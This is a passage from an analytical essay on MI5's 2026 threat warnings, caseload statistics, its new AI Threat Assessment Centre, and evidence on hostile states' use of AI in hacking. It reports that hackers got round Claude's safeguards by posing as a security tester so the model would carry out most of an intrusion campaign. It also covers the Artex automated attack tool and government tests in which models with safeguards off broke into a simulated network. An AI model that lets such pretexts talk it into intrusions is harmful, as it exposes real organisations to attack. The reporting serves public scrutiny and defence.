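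In terrorism, for example, the number of investigations was a poor guide to the number of plots that came close to killing people. By October 2020, MI5 and the police had disrupted 27 late-stage terrorist plots since 2017. The total had reached 43 by October 2024, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024). The 16 plots disrupted in those four years represent about half the earlier yearly rate. Yet a year later MI5 was running near-record volumes of terrorism investigations. MI5 and the police may have been stepping in earlier, so that fewer plots reached a late stage, or suspects may have become more numerous and less capable.

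### More resource than in the Cold War

In the quoted sentence, McCallum compares only MI5's resources, not the severity of the threats, but CNN introduces this part of the speech by saying that the threat from states has grown to eclipse the Cold War era. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at Western Europe, so a claim that today's threat is worse would need much more support than a staffing comparison.

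"Resource" could mean staff, money or some mixture. If it means money, the comparison depends on how MI5 adjusts for four decades or more of inflation. It also depends on which part of the Cold War is used, because MI5 changed substantially between 1950 and 1985. For much of the Cold War, MI5 watched British communists and others it considered subversive, some with ties to Moscow but many without. The Cold War total would be much larger if that work counted as countering state threats.

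McCallum probably understated the growth in staff numbers, though. In 2013/14, when all hostile states together took up 14.5% of its effort, MI5 already had slightly more people working on Russia than during the Cold War. If the share is now about half and MI5 hasn't shrunk, it has at least three times as many people working on hostile states as it did in 2013/14. He could accurately have said "several times more", at least if work on subversion is excluded.

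Even so, a staff several times larger doesn't mean the threat is several times larger, because some of the extra resources go towards finding spies who are harder to detect. Most Soviet intelligence officers in London worked from a few official buildings, so MI5 could follow them and see whom they met. When a Russian officer in Moscow recruits strangers over an encrypted app, MI5 has no one in London to follow, and the recruit could be almost anyone in the country. Finding one spy recruited this way may take far more people than finding one did in 1971, when the government removed 105 Soviet spies at once.

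### Whether it will last

McCallum's claim that this isn't a blip is a forecast, and the ten-year growth supports it only weakly, because two of the main causes are wars. Russia has attacked European countries largely because they arm Ukraine, and Iran gained a new motive when American bombers flew from Fairford. A settlement in either war could reduce the number of operations in Britain within a year or two. China's interest in British research doesn't depend on either war, nor does Iran's hostility to exiled broadcasters, which began long before the war of 2026. Without figures by country, nobody outside MI5 can say how much of the caseload would remain after a ceasefire in Ukraine.

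The case for planning as if the threat from hostile states will last is stronger than the case for forecasting that it will. After 1991, and again after 2001, British governments treated a quiet period as permanent, and MI5 then spent more than a decade rebuilding skills it had let go. If MI5 now keeps too many people on state threats, it wastes money and neglects some terrorism cases, but it can correct that fairly quickly. Having too few would take years to correct, because training an investigator who understands Russian or Chinese intelligence takes that long. This difference would justify permanent teams even if the chance of a lasting threat were only a little better than even.

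### Counts from outside MI5

Sabotage is the easiest state threat for outsiders to count, because a fire is visible whether or not MI5 is looking for it. The CSIS database of Russian attacks across Europe, which covers only a small part of all hostile activity, lists 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Sutherland cites more than 150 Russian-linked arson and explosive plots from February 2022 to February 2026, or about 37 a year. Both counts support the view that sabotage rose to a new level after the invasion of Ukraine.

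They are less useful for testing a fourfold rise over ten years, because neither comparison goes back to 2016 and both cover Europe as a whole. The totals are so small that reclassifying five fires in 2023 would turn a near-tripling into a doubling. Somebody also has to connect a fire with Russia, and an investigator in 2015 would have had less reason to check whether a burnt warehouse had supplied Ukraine. The early years of any such series are therefore likely to be too low, although this detection problem is milder than the one affecting MI5's caseload.

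The British police have reported even faster growth than MI5. In July 2025 senior officers in Counter Terrorism Policing, the national network that investigates both terrorism and state threats, said that its work on hostile states had grown fivefold since the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, or about 26% a year. This work made up more than a fifth of the network's casework, far below the half that McCallum's remarks suggest for MI5. The gap is understandable, because much of MI5's work on espionage never produces anything for the police to act on. The growth in police work shows that a growing number of cases went beyond suspicion. But the police figure isn't independent of MI5's, because MI5 passes many of these cases to the police.

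Charges under the National Security Act 2023 can't show the trend. The Act's new offences took effect in December 2023, so there could be no charges for the first seven years of the decade. The government also doesn't publish a regular total. Once a court has heard them, individual charges are still useful evidence that particular operations took place.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by the head of the NCSC, which handled more than 200 cyber incidents affecting British infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The NCSC linked about three quarters of them, or roughly 150, to states. It is part of GCHQ, so this is a government count but separate from MI5's. One year's figure cannot show whether such attacks are increasing, but it suggests that a caseload made up mostly of people, such as spies and hired arsonists, leaves out a large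 amount of hostile activity by hackers working from abroad.

The sabotage counts and the police figure together make it very unlikely that better detection explains the whole fourfold rise, since more warehouses and parcels did burn. It is much harder to say how much of the increase was real, and there is no outside count of espionage, which leaves no trace when it succeeds.

### MI5's budget and its secrets

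MI5 competes with hospitals and schools for public money, and a quadrupled caseload helps it argue for funding. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, describes MI5's primary mission, alongside defending the state, as ensuring its own survival in a "cutthroat public spending environment". Adler worked alongside MI5 on and off for twenty years, and the title suggests that he considers the danger real. The timing of the speeches sometimes fits his description. In October 2024, about three weeks before the new Labour government's first budget, Semafor reported McCallum's warning that threats were stretching the agency.

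This motive is more likely to have affected McCallum's choice of figures than their accuracy. In 2022 he gave the numbers of refused visas and Iranian threats, in 2024 the growth in investigations, in 2025 the growth in people under investigation, and in 2026 a ten-year change in caseload. A speaker who can pick a new measure each year will nearly always find one that has gone up. If investigations had fallen by 10% in the year to October 2026, he could have left that out and every sentence in the speech would still have been accurate.

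However, McCallum doesn't talk up every threat. Adler recounts that, in the week of the speech, Burnham made claims on a podcast about the impact of Russian propaganda on the 2016 Brexit referendum. McCallum responded that the Russian trolls "didn't appear to do all that much" over the years and would be delighted to be front-page news again. Adler had never seen a Director General come closer to publicly rebuking a sitting prime minister. Someone who only wanted to frighten ministers into spending more could have left Burnham's claims unchallenged.

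An older and more basic complaint is that MI5 keeps its evidence secret. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the socialist daily Morning Star, pointed out that McCallum had accused Russia and Iran of seeking "mayhem" on British streets but called the evidence "too sensitive to share". It recalled the false claims about weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 Iraq war, and suggested that McCallum was either preparing the public for conflict with Russia and Iran or blaming foreigners for Britain's own riots.

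Iraq is a fair precedent, although the editorial attributes the claims about Iraq's weapons to MI6. The official inquiry into the war found that the government had presented its judgements about the weapons with a certainty that the intelligence didn't justify. The public couldn't notice this because it couldn't see the intelligence. The editorial's claim that MI5 helped Salman Abedi, the Manchester Arena bomber, travel to fight in Libya is weaker. The public inquiry into the attack criticised MI5 for missing a significant chance to act on intelligence about him, which is a serious failure but different from helping him travel. American bombers did later attack Iran from a British base, but a warning can be true even if it is convenient for a policy.

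The court cases that concluded after the Morning Star published its editorial are the best answer to it. Earl's messages to his handler became public, a judge jailed the six Bulgarians, and a jury convicted Yuen and Wai after two months of evidence. Defence lawyers could challenge the evidence in these cases before anyone went to prison, whereas the evidence on Iraq wasn't properly tested until after the 2003 invasion. The convictions show that people in Britain have worked for Russia and China in the ways McCallum describes. They can't show how common such work is, because prosecutors bring only the cases they can prove without revealing too many secrets.

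Findings by other countries extend the evidence beyond Britain, but outsiders can check some of them more fully than others. Other specialists can examine the technical evidence on the attack on Polish energy sites, but not the intelligence behind Germany's accusation over the Leipzig drone. European services also exchange intelligence with MI5, so five agencies that agree may be relying on two or three original sources.

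MI5 could answer part of the objection by publishing a yearly index, with 2016 set at 100, for each of new state threat cases, open cases and the staff who work on them. McCallum has already disclosed that one of these has roughly quadrupled, so hostile services would learn little more from the other two. If new cases had grown much faster than staff, it would be far easier to believe that the threat itself had risen steeply.

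## October 2026: what McCallum said about AI, and MI5's new assessment centre

CNN summed up the speech as a warning that AI could supercharge "a wide array of threats from states and terrorists". McCallum's own words, as reported by Reuters, were narrower. He said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", a contest either side could win. He named terrorists as misusing AI, but in the AI remarks that reporters quoted, he said little or nothing about hostile states, which took up much of the rest of the speech.

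### Six claims about AI

The press reported six claims. They differ in who is supposed to be using AI and in whether the danger has already arrived.

| Use or risk | Who McCallum linked it to | Happening or possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-attack and defence | No one in particular | Happening |
| Propaganda tailored to individuals | No one in particular | Reports differ |
| Reconnaissance and attack planning | Terrorists | Attempts are happening |
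| AI-enabled drones | Terrorists, by implication | Unclear |
| Biological weapons | Terrorists, in most reports | Possible |
| AI that out-thinks people | The AI itself | Possible |

The cyber claim is the best supported. AI that finds software flaws can help both attackers, who use the flaws to break in, and owners, who repair them. Defenders can inspect their own code first, but they then have to install the repair on every machine, and a hospital may depend on equipment too old to repair. Two government pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in official systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the day before the speech. That is useful work, but it is hard to judge from the number whether attackers or defenders are ahead without some idea of how many of the flaws were serious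 and how many remain. The NCSC thinks attackers will "likely" be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, RUSI reports.

Reuters reports McCallum as saying that AI is producing propaganda tailored to individuals. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying only that it can. Either way, the change is mainly that tailoring takes less work. A propagandist once had to write one message for millions of people, but a language model can write a different one for each of them, using whatever they have posted online. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a video that Islamic State supporters made in 2024, after the attack on a Russian concert venue, with an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues. The video is good evidence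 that a small group can now make something that looks like television, but weaker evidence of tailoring, since every viewer saw the same newsreader.

On attack planning, McCallum said MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods. The word "seeking" leaves open whether they succeeded. A plotter who asks a chatbot about a building may learn nothing he couldn't have found in an hour with online maps. He also leaves a record of his questions, on his phone or with the chatbot company, so MI5 may catch a larger share of plotters who use AI than of those who don't.

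Reuters lists drones separately, but the sentence Adler quotes links them to the terrorists, "with AI-enabled drones adding a new twist". An ordinary drone needs a radio link to its pilot, which a jammer can cut. A drone with software that recognises objects through its camera can keep flying towards a target after the link is lost. The technical evidence Germany cited against Russia over the Leipzig drone concerned its parts and explosives, not AI.

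McCallum worried most about AI being misused for biological weapons, although Constantin makes clear that he was describing something that had not yet happened. Reuters and Anadolu Agency both link the warning to terrorists or extremist groups. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern.

The last claim involves no human enemy. McCallum said that people had no historical experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". He was describing a future danger, but smaller failures had already happened. On the day of the speech, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. The Cabinet Office had just announced work on how to report near misses and respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks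 with little supervision. Such incidents could also make state threats harder to attribute. If an agent run by a foreign intelligence service broke into a British power company, the service could say, perhaps truthfully, that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

### Where hostile states come in

Only the first two claims are likely to be mainly about states, and McCallum did not link either to a state in the words that Reuters and Constantin report. The cyber claim must include states, since the NCSC links most of the incidents it handles at British infrastructure to them. The next two claims are about terrorists. States also scout targets and fly drones, so they could use the same tools, but that is an inference, and McCallum is not quoted as saying it.

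He may have had good reasons for this. GCHQ does most of the British work against foreign hackers, so the AI cases MI5 knows best probably involve suspects whose phones it has examined. Naming a state could also show it which of its operations MI5 had noticed. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, was more direct that December. She told a conference in Doha that her service was monitoring how states and other malicious actors use and abuse AI, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026).

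The AI remarks therefore add little to McCallum's case that state threats have brought a new era. AI also explains little of the fourfold rise in MI5's caseload, because about six of the ten years had passed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The men who burned the warehouse in Leyton needed a messaging app, petrol and a car, but not AI. The caseload's faster growth after 2023 did coincide with the spread of AI tools, but it has other likely causes.

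### What changed in a year

McCallum had been more explicit about states in October 2025, when he said that terrorists used AI for propaganda and for scouting targets, and that state actors used it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber-attacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By 2026 he probably took states' continued use of AI for granted and focused on terrorists and the technology itself.

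His tone about AI systems acting on their own changed more. In 2025 he tempered the warning with reassurance. He said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", though it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, and British intelligence had begun work on the problem, according to LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*. A year later he told his audience about an actor that could out-think them. Khanna quotes him as saying that after 30 years in MI5, and reports of "untold thousands of threats", he was "not easy to alarm", which suggests he expected to sound alarmist.

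The work had also become more formal. McCallum described it as early thinking in 2025, and by October 2026 MI5 had a new assessment centre for it. The subject had changed a lot since his first speech in 2020, when AI was mostly a way for MI5 to search a suspect's files faster.

### Who gains most from AI

A common argument is that AI helps the least skilled most. It saves experts some time on tasks they can already do, such as writing a convincing message in English or finding a weakness in a website, but it lets beginners do things they couldn't do before. Pandith makes a version of this argument when she says that AI's "low barriers to entry" let any militant group with internet access produce highly personalised material.

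Lentzos disagrees, at least about biological weapons. In her view, AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. Even with the right information, practical know-how, materials and equipment remain large obstacles.

Both can be right because they concern different tasks. Propaganda consists almost entirely of words and pictures, which AI produces well. Most physical attacks also need someone to go somewhere, do something difficult and keep quiet about it.

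An example with invented numbers illustrates what this means for states and the people they hire. Suppose a sabotage operation succeeds only if the saboteur scouts the target properly, avoids detection before the attack and carries it out. A trained officer has a 90% chance at each stage, so he succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A hired amateur has a 30% chance of scouting properly and a 50% chance at each of the other stages, so he succeeds 7.5% of the time. Now suppose AI raises the chance of good scouting to 95% for both. The officer's overall chance rises only to 77%. The amateur's more than triples, to 24%, but even perfect scouting would raise it only to 25%.

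So the argument about less skilled actors applies only weakly to the GRU or China's Ministry of State Security, but more strongly to their proxies. It may matter most for Iran because, according to McCallum, its proxies' lack of skill limits what Iran can do in Britain.

The sponsor could also gain by running more recruits. A handler in Moscow who runs ten amateurs by hand might manage thirty if AI wrote his messages and translated the replies. With the numbers above, ten amateurs without AI would produce 0.75 successful attacks on average, and thirty with AI would produce about seven. AI would increase both the number of recruits and each one's chance of success, and these gains multiply, so a state that combines skilled handlers with unskilled recruits might benefit more than either group would alone.

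There are reasons to expect much less than that. Thirty amateurs give the police three times as many people to catch as ten would, and one arrest can expose the handler's methods. The mistakes that ruin amateurs are also often failures of character. Earl kept his handler's messages on his phone, and the defendant in the Swindon case allegedly talked to people he knew about his Russian contact. A chatbot might have advised against both, but the men would have had to ask for the advice and follow it.

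### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in the same speech. It is based in MI5 and draws on experts from the NCSC, the National Crime Agency (which deals with organised crime) and the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities). Constantin calls it MI5's third such centre, after the ones for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre dates from 2003 and sets the national threat level.

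AITAC is to produce "all-source" assessments, weighing secret intelligence together with police evidence, technical tests and public information. For example, an informant might report that an extremist has been telling friends that a chatbot helped him plan an attack. The extremist may be boasting, but if the police have his phone, they can see what he asked and what the chatbot answered. The AI Security Institute can put similar questions to the same model and judge whether the answers would have helped anyone. With all of this, an analyst can judge how serious the threat is, which would not be possible from the informant's report alone.

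McCallum said the centre would "separate the bluster from the realities". There is plenty of bluster, because companies benefit when their models sound powerful, extremists want to look dangerous, and security agencies compete for money. That competition is a slight problem for a centre inside MI5, although experts from three other bodies should make it harder for MI5's interests to shape the findings.

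The division of labour between MI5 and the AI Security Institute makes sense because a threat requires both capability and intent. The institute can find out what a model is able to do, but it lacks MI5's informants, who can report who wants to misuse one. The institute also has to test each new model, because tests of last year's model are a poor guide to this year's. The Cabinet Office said on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. Khanna adds that the intelligence agencies work with the institute to keep a capability edge over people who would misuse AI. This is separate from assessing threats, since it concerns what Britain's own agencies can do with the technology.

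Asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico Europe report that Constantin cites. Without it, departments might offer ministers competing views. A single view would clearly help a minister who has to decide within hours whether to warn hospitals about an attack, but competing views can be informative. When specialists disagreed about which Russian service had attacked the Polish energy sites, anyone who read both analyses knew how uncertain the answer was. A single version would need to show that kind of disagreement, which the government's case for war in Iraq did not do.

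Some overlap with the older centres also seems unavoidable. A fake video that Russia made with AI to influence a British election would concern both the state threats centre and AITAC, and someone would have to decide which one briefed ministers.

Constantin's account of the launch gives no budget or staff number and mentions no assessment that the centre has produced. The missing budget is normal, because the government publishes one combined figure for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether AITAC is a large new organisation or a few reassigned analysts. Pandith says that initiatives like it "make sense". I agree with the idea, but judging the centre's work will take longer. If every finding made public is that the danger is growing, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the centre is separating real threats from bluster. A published assessment that some widely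 feared use of AI was mostly bluster would be much better evidence that it is.

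## AI in state cyber-attacks and propaganda: the evidence to December 2026

The NCSC, which lends experts to MI5's new centre, has said much more than McCallum about how hostile states use AI. Between September and early December 2026, it published an annual review, a forecast to 2028 and several blog posts on the subject. In the same months, hackers used a free AI tool to attack banks and governments, and two new AI models broke into a fairly well-defended simulated company without human help.

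### What AI speeds up

In most intrusions, hackers choose a target, get in by deceiving someone or exploiting a software flaw, move from the first computer to more valuable ones, and sort through what they steal. At each stage, AI mostly does what a skilled person could already do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Stage | What AI speeds up for attackers | What it can do for defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
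| Choosing targets | Reading public information about thousands of organisations | Finding systems that an organisation has left exposed |
| Deceiving staff | Writing fluent, personal messages in any language | Flagging suspicious messages and logins |
| Finding weaknesses | Searching software for flaws | Finding the same flaws first and drafting repairs |
| Moving through a network | Trying many routes and adapting when one fails | Noticing unusual activity sooner than a person would |
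| Sorting stolen data | Translating, summarising and picking out valuable documents | Working out what the intruders took |

The NCSC's 2025 review confirmed that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models for reconnaissance, deception, finding flaws, evading detection and processing stolen data, HSToday reported. These uses cover almost every stage of a cyber-attack, but they don't show how often attacks succeeded only because of AI.

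The last stage probably matters more to spies than to criminals. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a million emails from a ministry. An analyst reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need about nine and a half years to finish. A language model could pick out the few hundred worth reading within days. This would happen on the service's own computers, where the victim can't see it, so the public evidence about AI in hacking comes mostly from the earlier stages, which are easier to detect.

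Defenders can use the same technology, but not as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that AI gets clearer feedback in attack because a break-in either works or doesn't, while it is often unclear whether a defensive action has prevented anything. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can shut down the business the defender is trying to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action, which takes away much of AI's speed.

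Six weeks later the NCSC seemed to take the opposite view, writing in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports the agency's warning that this advantage "is not a given". Both views can be right if Chismon is describing the next year or two and the review a longer period. Defenders are already finding flaws much faster. The developers of the core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. But publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

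The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. The funding for the two programmes totals less than 1% of that, although companies also spend their own money on defence.

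### State campaigns that used AI

The best-known account of a state hacking with AI comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In November 2025 it described a campaign it had detected in September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To get round the model's safeguards, the hackers pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

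Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got into only a small number of their targets. If that means three or four, their success rate was 10 to 13%. Claude's reports included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

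Several security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic named no victims, and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised it for publishing none of the technical traces that would help other defenders look for the same hackers. Others doubted that spies could get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users could. The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. Hackers had automated much of their routine work long before language models, and someone who picks the target and decides what to steal has made the most important choices even if he types very little. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so publicity about an alarming attack could help its business. China denied involvement.

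The complaint about missing evidence is still valid. The doubts about what Claude could do look much weaker now, because tests in 2026 showed newer models completing harder intrusions without human help.

In January 2025 Google found that Iranian groups used its Gemini models more than any other state's hackers did, mostly to research targets and draft text, and that AI had not given state hackers any new kind of attack. That November it described a program, used against Ukraine by hackers linked to Russia's GRU, that queried a language model for instructions while running. Google hadn't seen this in a real operation before, but a competent programmer could have written similar instructions in advance.

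The clearest state case of 2026 is again Chinese. Microsoft said Chinese state-backed hackers had used an AI tool called Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their computers (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Breaking into such a supplier can give hackers access to its customers' systems. The FBI counted attempted sign-ins to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers, in an alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attempts on this scale show how widely an automated attack can spread, but the FBI did not say how many succeeded.

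### Artex and the rise in attacks

Artex can use almost any language model to carry out a hacking operation that a person describes in ordinary words. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it free in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing defences. After criminals began to use it, the developer denied responsibility for their crimes and took it down, but copies stayed in circulation. The FBI said that in some attacks, hackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

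Many of the known victims were attacked for money. The FBI's alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The European Commission is a more plausible target for a foreign state. It detected an attack on 22 October that reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave and other personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had taken some services offline itself as a precaution. It did not identify the attackers and knew of no ransom demand. The absence of a known demand fits espionage slightly better than extortion, but it's weak evidence for either.

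A popular free tool also helps a state hide its involvement. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by the programs it wrote, as ESET did when it compared the program used in Poland with earlier work by Sandworm. If the GRU and a gang of thieves both download Artex, investigators can learn very little from the tool about who is using it.

It is hard to say how many people use Artex. Researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427. About nine in ten of those first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal clearly failed to stop its spread. The larger count covers almost six months of records, so some of those panels may have closed by the end, and both counts include panels run by researchers as well as criminals.

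The NCSC's statements about the number of attacks changed quickly that autumn. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes said AI was already making intrusions more efficient and warned of major change within months. In September, software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but experts had seen no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC was still saying much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

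Both statements could be true. Hackers could have been using AI in more of their attacks without making many more attacks in total, or victims' reports may have reached the NCSC in November. But the agency gave no number, and a rise from five cases to twenty would be marked but still small in absolute terms. It also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though that could change if someone designs a quieter tool.

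On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to a class of such tools, which it said hackers had used since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called the technology "Super Intelligence". Three weeks earlier the bureau had described Artex as a platform driven by a large language model. The new name is not evidence that the technology had changed. According to ThreatRoundup, people were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks, and the FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been.

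### A year or five months

The best-known figure for state hacking comes from a June 2026 lecture at RUSI by Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, who reported more than 200 infrastructure incidents, about 75% of which the agency linked to states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) made this sound much worse by attributing all 200 incidents to states and shortening the period. RUSI gives the period as the year to May 2026, which Computer Weekly probably misread as January to May.

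The NCSC's later figures support the view that the 200 infrastructure incidents occurred over a year rather than five months. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks, 337 of which needed its support, an average of about 28 a month. Two hundred infrastructure incidents in five months would be 40 a month, more than that average for incidents of every kind. Over a year, they would be about 17 a month, which is plausible.

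Other NCSC counts are harder to reconcile. It rated 80 of the 337 incidents as nationally significant, while POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives 204 of 429 for the previous year. That looks like a fall of about 60%, at a time when officials were warning that AI would bring more serious incidents. Yet Horne had told a conference in Glasgow that the NCSC was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that most now came from states, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the total would reach 80 in twenty weeks.

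The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the two annual totals may not show whether serious attacks became rarer. These figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so they can't be used to test the claim that AI amplifies state activity. The year they cover ended on 31 August, before the rise the NCSC reported in November.

### The forecasts to 2028

In November the NCSC published a forecast of how AI would affect hacking up to 2028. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its analysts combined classified intelligence with information from industry, universities and public sources. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the evidence. The table shows the main judgements that the agency and Horne gave in 2026 alongside the government's probability yardstick.

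| Judgement | NCSC's term | Range on the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will act as a force multiplier | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI will fundamentally change their goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
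| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China intends to use AI against UK infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, the NCSC judged it "unlikely" that AI would fundamentally change what hostile states and criminals want. On the probability yardstick, that means about a three in ten chance. The NCSC can hardly have meant a chance that high, and probably used the word in its everyday sense. China wanted British technology and Russia wanted to weaken support for Ukraine before either had useful AI, and it's difficult to see why a better tool would change their goals.

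The NCSC's confidence about efficiency is also hard to compare from year to year. In a May 2025 assessment, it said that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. In 2026 it called greater speed, scale and efficiency only "highly likely". The agency was probably making slightly different claims each time, rather than becoming less sure during a year in which AI improved enormously.

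The forecast that attracted most attention was of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a press release for its annual review, carried the forecast under a headline about attacks "within two years". But the forecast is about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals carry out most ransomware attacks, so the forecast could come true without any state's involvement. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions both the forecast and China's capability in its opening sentence, which makes the two easy to confuse.

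The forecast could also come true in an undramatic way. Programmers already use AI to write much ordinary software, and criminals have no reason not to do the same. By 2028, most ransomware might be written with some help from AI. Using it to attack one water company's billing system would arguably fulfil the forecast, although most readers probably imagined a power cut.

Horne said China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure and other strategic targets. "Highly likely" applies to the intent. "Best positioned" ranks China above other states, but isn't an estimate of how much damage it could do or a prediction that it will attack. A state can also break into a power company's network years in advance to have the option of attacking it during a war. The NCSC's review calls China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge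 to the UK, and describes Russia as the most audacious threat. China, Russia and Iran have all denied similar accusations.

Horne also said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The yardstick does not define "real prospect", but this may be his most useful prediction because the NCSC should know by the summer of 2027 whether it was right. The NCSC could publish the number of AI-assisted incidents so that others can check.

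### The December test

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research. In earlier tests AISI had planted a route for the models to find, but this time it planted none and followed many recommended security practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping hackers.

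GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on an intrusion test that AISI had spent five months building. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median cost was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Models solved the test the first time it was used. As of April, no publicly available model had completed an easier one.

Twelve successes out of twelve on the same network are weak evidence of how the models would perform on other networks. The simulated company was smaller than most real ones, had no cloud systems or staff, and had nobody watching for intruders. AISI also accidentally misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access than intended. These limitations are serious, especially the lack of defenders, because the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen in the real world were easy to detect. However,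 AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or more time might have improved them.

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those without basic protections. That phrase spans two levels of the yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 40%. The NCSC also wrote that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC concluded organisations had to reassess their resilience immediately.

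Hostile states can't simply download GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. But AISI estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, and the NCSC expects these to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. A state could then run such a model on its own computers.

That would also make its activity harder to document. Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using Anthropic's service, and Google found Iranian hackers in the same way. Neither company would see anything if the hackers ran a model on government computers in Beijing or Tehran. The FBI finds that most attackers using Artex already prefer Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, which are cheap and refuse few requests. Fewer reports from American companies in 2027 may therefore be weak evidence that states are using AI less.

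### Propaganda: quantity, tailoring and effect

McCallum's other AI claim that probably concerns states was about propaganda written for each individual. How much propaganda a state can produce, how well it fits the reader and whether it changes anyone's mind are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

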